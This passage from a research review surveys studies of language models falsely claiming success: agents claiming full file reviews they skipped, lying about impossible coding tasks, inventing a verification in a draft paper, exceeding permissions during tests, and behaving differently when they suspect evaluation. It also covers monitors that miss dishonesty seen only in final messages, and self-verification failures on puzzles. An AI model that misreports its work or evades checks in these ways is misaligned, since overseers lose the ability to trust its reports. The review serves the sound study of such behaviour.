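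Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. Their reports on these incomplete reviews divided as follows:

| The agent's report | Incomplete reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed full coverage | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Among incomplete reviews, Grok-4.6 had the lowest share of explicit false claims, and Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B had the highest, at 74%. Larger models that had skipped material were no less likely to make a false claim than smaller models in the same family. The amount skipped also made little difference, as agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

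Smyth and colleagues did not label what agents said after complete reviews, so the study can't show how much more often agents claimed full coverage when it was true than when it was false. But at least 53% of the claims of full coverage were false, because agents made 409 false claims and could have made at most 366 true ones, one for each complete review.

The test for a complete review was lenient. An agent got credit for a file if one line unique to that file had appeared in its context, and 18% of the agents that passed had read less than half of the lines. A stricter test would have found more incomplete reviews. The labels were also not blind to the outcome, because the language model that labelled the reports could see which files each agent had missed. It needed that list to compare the report with the log, but it could have written down what the agent claimed before seeing the list.

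The false claims had practical consequences: agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had hidden in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers had been told not to rely on the reviews. Accurately reporting a failure is therefore no sign of better work, and a study that rewarded agents only for finding defects would have ranked those that admitted gaps last.

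The 52.8% figure measures how often these models misreport gaps in tedious work where shortcuts are tempting, and is not an average across everything agents do. Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus.

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 real opening messages from users of K-Dense Web, their company's research assistant. A user might attach experimental data and ask which genes differ between two groups. Such requests have no answer key, so three language models judged each of the 1,602 runs after reading a log of the model's actions and opening the files it had produced. The judges could attach any of sixteen labels for types of failure. They used "overclaiming" most often, in 31.4% of their 4,806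 assessments.

The judges often disagreed about which runs involved overclaiming. At least one judge applied the label to 54.4% of runs, at least two to 26.9%, and all three to 12.9%. About half of the labeled runs therefore had the label from only one judge. The estimated rate of overclaiming depends on how many judges must agree, and Brueckner and colleagues had no human experts check the labels, so there is no good reason to prefer one threshold to another.

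The 31.4% also has a different denominator from the false claim rate, because it covers all assessments, including those of successful work. A judge could apply the label to an otherwise sound analysis that states a conclusion too strongly. K-Bench is therefore weaker evidence than OverclaimBench about what models say when they fail, although its tasks are more typical of what people ask for.

### Impossible tasks

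When a task has no solution, every attempt fails, so the rate of false claims is the same whether it is counted per attempt or per failed attempt. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tests models on an impossible programming task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 lied about completing this task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the earlier GPT-5.4 and 10% for the earlier GPT-5.3 Codex.

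These three figures are reasonably comparable with one another, but not with Apollo's older results for GPT-5, which changed greatly with the definition of deception. The card does not specify what happened in the other 71% of GPT-5.5's samples. The model may have admitted failure in all of them, or said nothing in some.

Models also sometimes notice that they are being tested. Across Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 wrote in 22% of samples that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, compared with 17% for an early version of GPT-5.4. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it may make more false claims in ordinary use than these figures suggest. The difference is hard to estimate because a model can suspect a test without writing so.

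OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives no rate for the impossible task in its section on Apollo's tests. In a separate measurement, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then used a language model to label the replies. Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. This rate covers all replies, not just those where the model failed, so it does not show that Sol is more likely to admit a failure.

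The card also describes a case from inside the company that resembles a false claim about a puzzle. Sol edited a draft research paper to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew it had not been. When challenged, Sol found that the script had assigned the expected value without calculating the integral. This case shows a recent model inventing a check, but a single case can't establish how often that happens.

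Researchers may need to read both the model's reasoning and its final message to catch such cases. OpenAI tested whether a monitor given only Sol's reasoning could detect dishonesty about impossible coding tasks and broken tools. In some of the cases the monitor missed, Sol had planned to be open about the problem, but its final message presented unverified work as finished. A classifier given only the reasoning would wrongly count these cases as admissions. The UK's AI Security Institute saw the opposite pattern when it tested Sol. Sol's reasoning described a strategy as cheating, but its message to the user played the cheating down or left it out, so a classifier given only the message could miss it.

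In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI later reported a test of whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The company modelled the test on an incident in which its agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, exceeded its permissions in 48% of cases, and Astra never did. These results do not measure how often models make false claims, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still claim a success it has not achieved. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

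Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to lie when it rates the harm as low. A model that calls an invalid Sudoku valid usually hasn't been told to lie, so a model could do badly on one test and well on the other.

### Do these rates carry over to puzzles?

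The results from files, research and programming make it unsafe to assume that recent models report their puzzle failures accurately. They don't provide a number for puzzles, because the rate for a single model can change greatly from one kind of work to another. Three models appear in both OverclaimBench and K-Bench:

| Model | False claims of full coverage, share of all file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | Overclaiming label, share of all assessments (Brueckner and colleagues) |
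|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 32.6% |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same rate on file reviews, but on research requests the judges flagged Opus 5 for overclaiming about five times as often as GPT-5.6-sol. Part of the difference may come from the judges, since GPT-5.6-sol was one of the three, and Brueckner and colleagues found that it scored its own work too generously. The models also ran in different software in the two studies. Whatever the cause, the file-review rates could not have been used to predict the research-request rates, and they are no better a basis for predicting rates on Sudoku.

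Puzzles also differ from file reviews in what a model must do to report accurately. An agent that skipped a file has a record of its own actions in its context, and its report only has to match that record. A model that has filled in a whole Sudoku grid has not obviously skipped anything, so to find out that the grid is invalid, it must compare the digits in each row, column and box, and it can get that comparison wrong. False claims might be more common on puzzles because the model may not notice the error. They might also be rarer, if models are more careful about a grid with definite rules than about a long, tedious review. The file reviews don't show which effect is larger.

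They are more informative about statements such as "I have checked every column", which, like "I have read every file", is a claim about work done. If agents misreport which files they opened even when they have access to the log, there is little reason to trust a model's unsupported statement that it checked a puzzle.

Impossible tasks, like puzzles, also have a definite standard of success. But a model that fails an impossible programming task may have seen its tests fail repeatedly, while a wrong Sudoku grid can look finished. The 29% for GPT-5.5 is therefore better evidence about models that have had clear signs of failure than about models that have overlooked a mistake.

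Tool access also affects the comparison, because the agents in these studies could run programs and the models in *Sudoku-Bench* and *ConstraintBench* could not. Seely and colleagues point out that ordinary Sudokus and variants built from standard rules are straightforward for a model that can run a solver. Such a model could also run a checker before claiming success. Puzzles whose rules are hard to turn into code would still be difficult, and a model might write a checker for the wrong rules and then truthfully report that its answer had passed.

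However, having tools does not guarantee careful reports. In K-Bench, Claude Opus 5 averaged 24 actions per run to check its own work, compared with 0.6 for Gemma 4 31B. The judges still used the overclaiming label in 33% of their assessments of Opus 5, compared with 44% for Gemma.

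## Can a model tell that its own answer is wrong?

A model that calls an invalid grid valid may have missed the error, or it may have had some sign of it and claimed success anyway. Researchers test whether a model can spot its errors by asking it to judge its own answers. The results vary with the model, the puzzle and the prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 approved many invalid plans in one experiment and rejected almost every valid graph colouring in another. Some later models do much better, but a model's judgement of its own answer often adds little information, partly because models tend to accept their own mistakes more readily than those of other models.

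In the basic experiment, a model solves a set of puzzles, then receives each puzzle with its own answer in a new prompt and judges whether the answer is valid. A checker then tests the answers to show how many of the model's verdicts were wrong. Researchers need to report both the false acceptance rate (the share of invalid answers that the model calls correct) and the false rejection rate (the share of valid answers that it calls wrong). Both are needed because a model that rejected every answer would have a false acceptance rate of zero, even if it couldn't recognise errors.

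In many studies, the model checks its answers in a loop. If it rejects an answer, it explains what is wrong and tries again, until it accepts an answer or reaches a limit, often 15 rounds. Because the loop also gives the model extra attempts, researchers compare it with a loop in which a checker judges the answers instead.

### GPT-4 as solver and judge

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 graph-colouring puzzles, each with 10 to 17 points. GPT-4 solved 16 of them in a single attempt. When it checked its own colourings and tried again, it ended with a valid colouring for only one puzzle. It produced a valid colouring for 40 of the puzzles at some stage but approved none of these, and the four colourings it did approve were all invalid. For 39 of the 40 puzzles, it claimed that two linked points had the same colour when no such pair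 existed. For the other, the valid colouring came in the last round and became the final answer only because the loop ended.

In planning, GPT-4 had the opposite fault of accepting wrong answers. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid, and GPT-4 rejected only one of them. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, a false acceptance rate of 84%.

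That rate probably overstates how readily GPT-4 accepted invalid plans, because it covers only the last plan for each puzzle. The loop ended as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so most of the plans it rejected were not counted. GPT-4 wrote an average of 3.48 plans per puzzle, or about 348 in total. At most 293 of these were invalid, so the false acceptance rate over all plans could have been as low as 13%. But a user would see only the plans GPT-4 accepted, and 38 of those 92 (41%) were invalid.

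In 2024, Stechly and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 puzzles in each of four domains: graph colouring, the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for its actions and conditions, so a move might be called "succumb". The table shows the share of puzzles that GPT-4 solved.

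| Puzzle | Single attempt | Loop with GPT-4 as judge | Loop with a checker as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% |

The checker in the last column gave GPT-4 feedback only on whether its answer was right. When the checker also identified the first error, accuracy rose to 87% in Blocksworld but hardly changed in the other domains. Without any feedback, GPT-4 solved 40% of the graph colourings and 68% of the Blocksworld puzzles when it made 15 separate attempts at each and a checker picked out any valid answer. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several attempts and a reliable checker.

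Judging its own answers clearly hurt GPT-4's performance in graph colouring. GPT-4 also solved two fewer puzzles in the Game of 24 and four fewer in Mystery Blocksworld, but these drops could be due to chance.

Stechly and colleagues separately tested GPT-4's verdicts on a larger set of proposed answers. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how often GPT-4 was wrong when it approved an answer.

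| Puzzle | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Invalid share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) | 83% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) | 33% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) | 40% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's larger fault was rejecting valid answers, so its low false acceptance rates there do not show that it could spot errors. It accepted 6.5% of the invalid colourings and only 4.2% of the valid ones, so its approval was no sign that a colouring was valid. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76% of the time.

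The two versions of Blocksworld have the same logic, yet GPT-4's false rejection rate was 15.5% in one and 97.1% in the other. Changing the names of the actions would not affect a checker that applied the rules.

Most of the answers in the separate test were not GPT-4's own, at least in graph colouring. The counts there match those of the 2023 study, in which GPT-4 produced only 100 of the 500 colourings and the rest were generated by other means, some at random. These error rates therefore measure how well GPT-4 judged answers in general, and the loops are better evidence of how well it judged its own.

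### Better instructions and larger models

GPT-4's results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results on Blocksworld with models from 2024. When the models critiqued their own answers without an outside checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%.

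The prompt listed what must be true before each action and what the action changes, then instructed the model to go through the plan one action at a time, checking those conditions and working out the new positions of the blocks. Taking a majority vote over five such checks brought Gemini's accuracy close to its accuracy with a perfect checker.

Gemini must have rejected many of its invalid plans to improve this much. If it had accepted every plan, the loop would have stopped at the first one and accuracy would have stayed at 49.8%. However, Gemma-2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld with this method. On a harder puzzle about delivering packages, Gemini's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 32.8%, so it still failed most of the time.

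Results on Sudoku are similar. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 288 4×4 Sudokus, each with a single solution. Each model wrote 128 answers to every puzzle and judged each answer once, with instructions to check the given digits and every row, column and box. The paper compared the accuracy of the answers the model accepted with that of all the answers.

Of the 23 models, only four gained more than one percentage point, and all four had at least 70 billion parameters:

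| Model | All answers | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 72B Instruct | 8.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Being large did not ensure that a model could tell when its answer was wrong. Only 0.8% of the answers Llama 3 70B accepted were right, compared with 1.6% of all its answers. After seeing the results, Song and colleagues guessed that most models' training had included examples of checking mathematical solutions but not Sudoku solutions.

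Even in the best case, more than two-thirds of the grids the model accepted were wrong. The model may still have rejected most invalid grids. More than nine in ten of its answers were wrong to begin with, so accepting even a fairly small share of them would let through more invalid grids than there were valid grids in total.

### How much does a check add?

The usefulness of a check therefore depends on how often the solver is right as well as on the judge's two error rates. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, combine all three in a measure called verifier gain:

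```
verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy
precision     = valid answers accepted / all answers accepted
```

If each acceptance counts as a claim that the answer is valid, precision is the share of claims that are true, or one minus the share that are false. It is also the accuracy a model would reach by making fresh attempts until the judge accepted one. In the invented example below, two judges assess a solver's 60 valid and 40 invalid answers.

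| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Invalid answers accepted | 20 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Correct verdicts | 74% | 74% |
| Precision | 54/74 = 73% | 36/38 = 95% |
| Verifier gain | 13 points | 35 points |

Both judges give the right verdict 74% of the time, but the strict judge is far more useful for filtering out invalid answers. But it accepts only 38% of answers, so the solver needs an average of about 2.6 attempts per accepted answer, compared with 1.4 for the lenient judge. A judge that accepted every answer would have a precision of 60% and a gain of zero.

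To test verifier gain, Lu and colleagues paired 12 solvers with 12 judges and allowed each solver up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

The prediction can fail if the error rates were measured on a different set of answers. GPT-4's error rates in the Game of 24 imply a precision of about 29% for a solver that is right 5% of the time, but in the loop GPT-4 ended with only 3% right. Stechly and colleagues measured those error rates on 1,000 puzzles ranging from easy to hard, but ran the loop on the 100 hardest.

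The full study covered 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine sets of problems. Lu and colleagues generated two of these sets as constraint puzzles:

- **3SAT:** 1,000 formulas with two to eight variables and two to eight clauses, each clause containing three literals.
- **Sudoku:** 1,000 grids of size 9×9, each with only 12 empty cells.

These puzzles are easy. A random assignment satisfies eight clauses about a third of the time if each clause has three different variables. The Sudokus start with 69 of their 81 digits in place, so the results are weak evidence about grids that take a long search to solve.

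The other seven sets tested matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, and factual knowledge. Verification generally helped more on Sudoku, 3SAT and mathematics than on factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Lu and colleagues report results for individual tasks only in graphs, so the paper gives no exact false acceptance rate for Sudoku or 3SAT.

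The study compared three arrangements, in which a model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, or those of models in other families. A family is a series such as Qwen3, whose members differ in size. Judging its own answers gave the smallest gains, and judging other families' answers usually gave the largest.

Models that were better at solving problems also judged answers more accurately overall. But they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own model family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. As a result, stronger solvers gained no more from checking their own work than weaker ones did.

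Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Qwen models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For these models, that training included GRPO. The trained models solved more problems and rejected fewer valid answers, but they also accepted more of their own invalid answers and gained less from self-verification.

### Models that check while solving

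A possible explanation is that stronger models already check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

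Checking during solving could raise the false acceptance rate even if the model had become no worse at spotting errors. Suppose a model would make 50 errors in 100 puzzles, but catches and fixes 30 of them by checking its work. The 20 invalid answers that remain are the ones its check missed. If the model then runs much the same check again, it will probably accept most of them. Its false acceptance rate will look very high, although checking has removed more than half of the original errors.

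This explanation is plausible, but the phrase count is weak evidence for it, because a model's wording doesn't reliably show whether it checked anything. The families also differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to prevent a model from checking while it solves, then measure whether a separate check helps more.

If the explanation is right, a reasoning model's invalid final answers would tend to be those it cannot recognise as invalid, so asking "are you sure?" would catch few of them.

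### Are a model's own errors harder for it to spot?

Stronger solvers may also accept more of their own errors because those errors are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judges caught a much smaller share of strong models' errors than of weak models' errors. A strong model judging its own work sees only these harder errors, so Lu and colleagues' comparison does not show that errors are harder for a model to spot when they are its own.

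Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected more valid answers when problems were hard, but found no consistent link between difficulty and the share of invalid answers that judges caught. Harder puzzles may therefore lead judges to reject more valid answers without accepting more invalid ones.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates the effect of authorship more carefully, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same wrong answers, which came from all six. The prompts hid which model had written each answer, and the analysis adjusted for each judge's general leniency and for differences among the models' errors. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a judge that accepted half of the comparable errors by other models would accept between 70% and 90% of its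 own.

This effect may differ in size for puzzles. A model that misreads a scan when answering will probably misread it again when checking its answer, but a Sudoku prompt gives every digit as text. Still, a model could repeat a mistaken deduction or overlook the same column twice.

Lu and colleagues found across their nine sets of problems that two models were more likely to accept each other's wrong answers when they wrote similar solutions. This suggests that a model from a different family would be a better judge than a second copy of the solver.

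### Failing to see an error or failing to look for it

A model may be able to recognise an error but never check its own work for it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same mistake in different parts of a conversation. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's own reply begins "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer. Tsui records whether the model goes on to reach the right answer.

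The self-correction blind spot is the proportional drop in accuracy when the mistake appears in the model's own reply:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own mistake / accuracy after user's mistake)
```

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the mistakes in user messages and 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, on problems that ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. It was about the same (62.8%) on tasks involving logical deduction and keeping track of objects. The mistakes were identical in user messages and the models' own replies, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

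Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, with no further training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added word, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that such models often write "wait" unprompted.

However, Tsui planted these mistakes, and the model would not have made many of them itself. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as part of the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, so attributing a real error to someone else was usually not enough to get the model to correct it.

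Those percentages are a lower limit on how often the models could detect their errors, because Tsui gave credit only for reaching the right answer. The reply "this is wrong, but I can't fix it" would have scored nothing. In a study of false claims, that reply would count as a success, because a model can report that a Sudoku grid is invalid without solving the puzzle.

The blind spot is also separate from a model's tendency to accept its own errors. Lu and colleagues' prompt described every answer as a student's work, and *Verification Mirage* hid who wrote each answer, so neither study presented the answer to the judge as its own. Presenting a model's grid as someone else's may therefore make the model look for errors without enabling it to find the ones it missed before.

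### Evidence from 2026

Results for the newest models are mixed and come from related tasks. In the coding study described earlier, two models overrated their own results and another usually underrated them. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

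Every model was worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones, much as GPT-4 was in graph colouring. In an extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs for one group of tasks blocked every attempt to get an invalid solution accepted, but they accepted only 23% of the valid ones.

Writing a program to check someone else's work is different from judging one's own answer, and the rules of Sudoku are much easier to turn into code than the requirements of an office or programming task. None of these studies measures how often a 2026 frontier model accepts its own invalid Sudoku grids. The basic experiment could measure this, provided the puzzles were hard enough for the model to fail and tools were switched off so that it could not write a checker.

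## Why does a model's check pass an invalid answer?

A model's check can pass an invalid answer because the model misreads the puzzle, tests only some of the rules, or reviews its answer without questioning it. Researchers have found signs of all three in models' written reasoning. But that reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model can write out a check that didn't affect its answer or mention a check it never made.

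### Misremembered rules

A check against the wrong rules can reject a valid answer or accept an invalid one. Suppose a puzzle has three points to colour red or blue, and linked points must have different colours. The first point is linked to the second, and the second to the third, so red, blue, red is valid. A model that mistakenly adds a link between the first and third points will reject this colouring and conclude that no valid one exists. But if the puzzle does include that link and the model leaves it out, the model will accept red, blue, red even though it breaks the rules.

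Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, found that reasoning models often invent links between points in colouring puzzles. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, on 500 puzzles with eight points and four colours. Each prompt listed every link. They presented each puzzle to the models five times as a mathematical graph and five times as a story about friends who refuse to wear the same colour of shirt. For nearly every model, most errors were claims that a solvable puzzle was impossible.

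The researchers used a program to search the models' reasoning and explanations for links that were not in the puzzle, and reviewed the results by hand. They worked out whether each false claim of impossibility would have been true if the invented links had been real. In the mathematical version, 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false claims would have been true, but only 17 of 143 from Grok 3 Mini Beta at its low reasoning setting. In the story version, 15 of Gemini's 16 would have been true. The search probably missed some invented links, so the true shares may be higher.

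An invented link could be a justification for a wrong answer rather than its cause, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that did not depend on reading the reasoning. The link that models invented most often was generally the one between points 6 and 7, in puzzles with points numbered 0 to 7. The researchers generated solvable puzzles that lacked this link and would become unsolvable if it were added. Almost all the models made more errors on these than on other solvable puzzles with the same number of links, which is good evidence that the invented links caused errors.

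However, these errors made the models too strict, which explains why a model calls a solvable puzzle impossible but not why it passes an invalid answer. A model could pass an invalid answer because it forgot a link, but Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for forgotten links, which are harder to detect in a text than invented ones. Indirect evidence suggested to them that forgetting links is much rarer than inventing them.

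GPT-4 was also too strict in the graph-colouring study described earlier. A conference poster by Stechly and colleagues breaks down GPT-4's mistakes in judging colourings. The table gives the counts behind the poster's percentages, for about 100 colourings of each kind.

| Colourings that GPT-4 judged | Invented links | Misstated colours | Both | Neither | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
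| Valid | 72 | 29 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Valid, then one point recoloured to clash | 52 | 24 | 5 | 24 | 187 |
| GPT-4's own | 41 | 26 | 6 | 27 | 240 |
| Random | 26 | 10 | 5 | 66 | 736 |

The four categories for valid colourings add up to 110, so the poster's figure of 66% for invented links is a share of labels, not of colourings. GPT-4 made fewer of these mistakes with random colourings. Stechly and colleagues point out that a random colouring had about seven real conflicts, so even a guess was likely to hit one. The smaller number of mistakes therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 read the random colourings more carefully.

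GPT-4 reported conflicts that did not exist by misstating colours, but the same error could hide a real conflict. In rare cases it reversed the rule and objected that two points of the same colour were *not* linked. A model that applied this reversed rule consistently would approve some invalid colourings.

A model may also miss a rule because it remembers a familiar version of the puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on well-known logic puzzles and on altered versions, which often had trivial answers. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they answered the puzzle they remembered. A check against the remembered rules would pass such an answer, but the study did not ask models to judge their own answers.

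A model can explain a rule correctly and then misapply it. *SATQuest* (2025) prints part of a SAT solution in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly explains that a clause needs only one true literal. The model later reads a clause that requires one of two variables to be false as requiring both to be false. This misreading is too strict to let an invalid assignment pass, since any assignment that makes both variables false also satisfies the real clause. But at the end of the same solution, DeepSeek-R1 approves its assignment because the other clauses "seem to have been handled earlier". The formula had 40 clauses, and an assignment that broke any of the unchecked ones would have passed.

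### Partial checks

A model that skips a check may still be able to do it. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested two models that had a checking tool. A Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 first replies, while a Gemma model made none. The Qwen model corrected all 33 when it received evidence against its claims.

A model may also check the most prominent rule and neglect the rest. *When Verification Fails* tested eight commercial models for this, using claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. The ordinary false claims had an error in their most prominent part, such as a changed number. In a harder set, that part was correct and the error was in a less obvious part, such as a relationship between two trends in a chart.

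All eight models rejected a smaller share of the harder false claims than of the easier ones in all three areas. For clinical trials, GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 94% to 89% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 87% to 74%. For charts, Gemini's fell from 87% to 61%. Giving models the relevant facts separately did not consistently help, but explaining how the facts fitted together did, so the main difficulty was combining them. Telling Gemini to list and test every part of a claim made it stricter, but it also rejected more true claims.

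Checking a finished Sudoku is easier in this respect, because each broken rule shows up within a single row, column or box. A partial check would skip some of these groups, most likely the boxes. The way models solve the puzzles hints at this. In *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language*, Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) gave four small and mid-sized open models 2,293 Sudokus on 6×6 grids. The best model, Gemma-2 9B, completed 6.7% of rows and 6.5% of columns correctly, but only 3.9% of boxes. These results are for solving, so they don't show that the model skips boxes when it checks a grid.

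Models also overlook conditions in everyday problems. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave four models 500 two-option questions in which a practical condition in the prompt determined the answer. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Some models followed a more noticeable cue instead of the condition.

Rereading a check may not reveal what it left out. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked four models whether the answer followed. The models, which had 2 to 26 billion parameters, approved 78% to 99% of these solutions. Approval was sometimes reasonable, because a reader can often infer a missing step. But the largest model flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact and only 5% of those with a missing step, which suggests that it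 detected additions more easily than omissions.

### How many clues does it take to refute a wrong answer?

Some false statements are harder to refute because no single clue contradicts them. Suppose a logic puzzle asks which pet a Dane owns, and someone proposes the dog. If one clue places the Dane in the first house and another places the dog in the third, the two clues together refute the proposal, but neither does alone.

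In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used a solver to calculate how many clues it takes to refute wrong answers to 24 questions about logic puzzles. The questions came in pairs that shared a puzzle and its clues. In each pair, one question's wrong answer could be refuted with a single clue, while the other's took 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues. Eight models answered with their reasoning modes switched off, and a user then insisted on the wrong answer three times.

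The models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. The rate rose earlier for some models than for others. GLM-5.2 went from 13% at four clues to 67% at eight, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero up to eight clues and reached 30% at twelve. When models held firm on the easier questions, they often quoted the clue that contradicted the user.

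Most of the models that gave in had no reliable answer of their own. On the harder questions, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they usually could not solve the puzzle, but only 3.5% of the time when they usually could. Two models were also tested at maximum reasoning effort, where they solved nearly all the harder questions and never gave in on a logic puzzle or system of equations.

These models were responding to a persistent user, so the percentages don't measure how often models err when checking their own answers. The number of clues needed to refute a mistake also matters less once a model has filled in the whole grid, because a single broken rule then shows that the grid is wrong. It matters more during solving. A model that wrongly decides early on that the Dane owns the dog may need to combine a dozen clues to discover the mistake, and may base the rest of its answer on it.

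### Checks that only confirm

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep examining it before they reply. Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) studied how often this changes the result. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used a language model to mark every point where a solution reached a possible answer. They called the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection.

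In over 90% of reflections, the model either repeated the same wrong answer or stayed with a correct one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of a solution, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure makes the models' checks look worse than they were, because many of the first answers were right, and a good check should confirm a right answer. The share of wrong answers that the models corrected is a better measure. For example, if a model's first answers were right 70% of the time and its final answers 73%, it corrected a net 3 of every 30 wrong answers. That is still a poor record, though this count leaves out cases where a model noticed an error but could not find the right answer.

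Training on examples with more reflection did not fix this. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions that reached six possible answers before stopping, and compared them with versions trained on solutions that stopped at the first. The six-answer versions were about 4 points more accurate on average, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and reflection after the first answer contributed only 0.3 points.

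Models can also stick with early mistakes in puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used puzzle simulators to check the intermediate solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. In failed attempts, the model often settled on an early wrong answer and used the rest of its token budget without recovering.

The amount of checking a model writes out is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared correct and incorrect SAT reasoning from the same models. OLMo2-13B wrote less checking when it was wrong, but the differences for the Llama models were small or inconsistent. All three models backtracked more often when they were wrong, so frequent backtracking does not show that a model has caught its errors.

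A model can also detect that it is stuck and still submit an invalid answer. *TopoBench* (2026) used a language model to label 455 failed attempts at five kinds of spatial puzzle, and found explicit statements of giving up in the reasoning of 76% of them. In such cases, the invalid answer may not have passed any check.

### Explanations written after the fact

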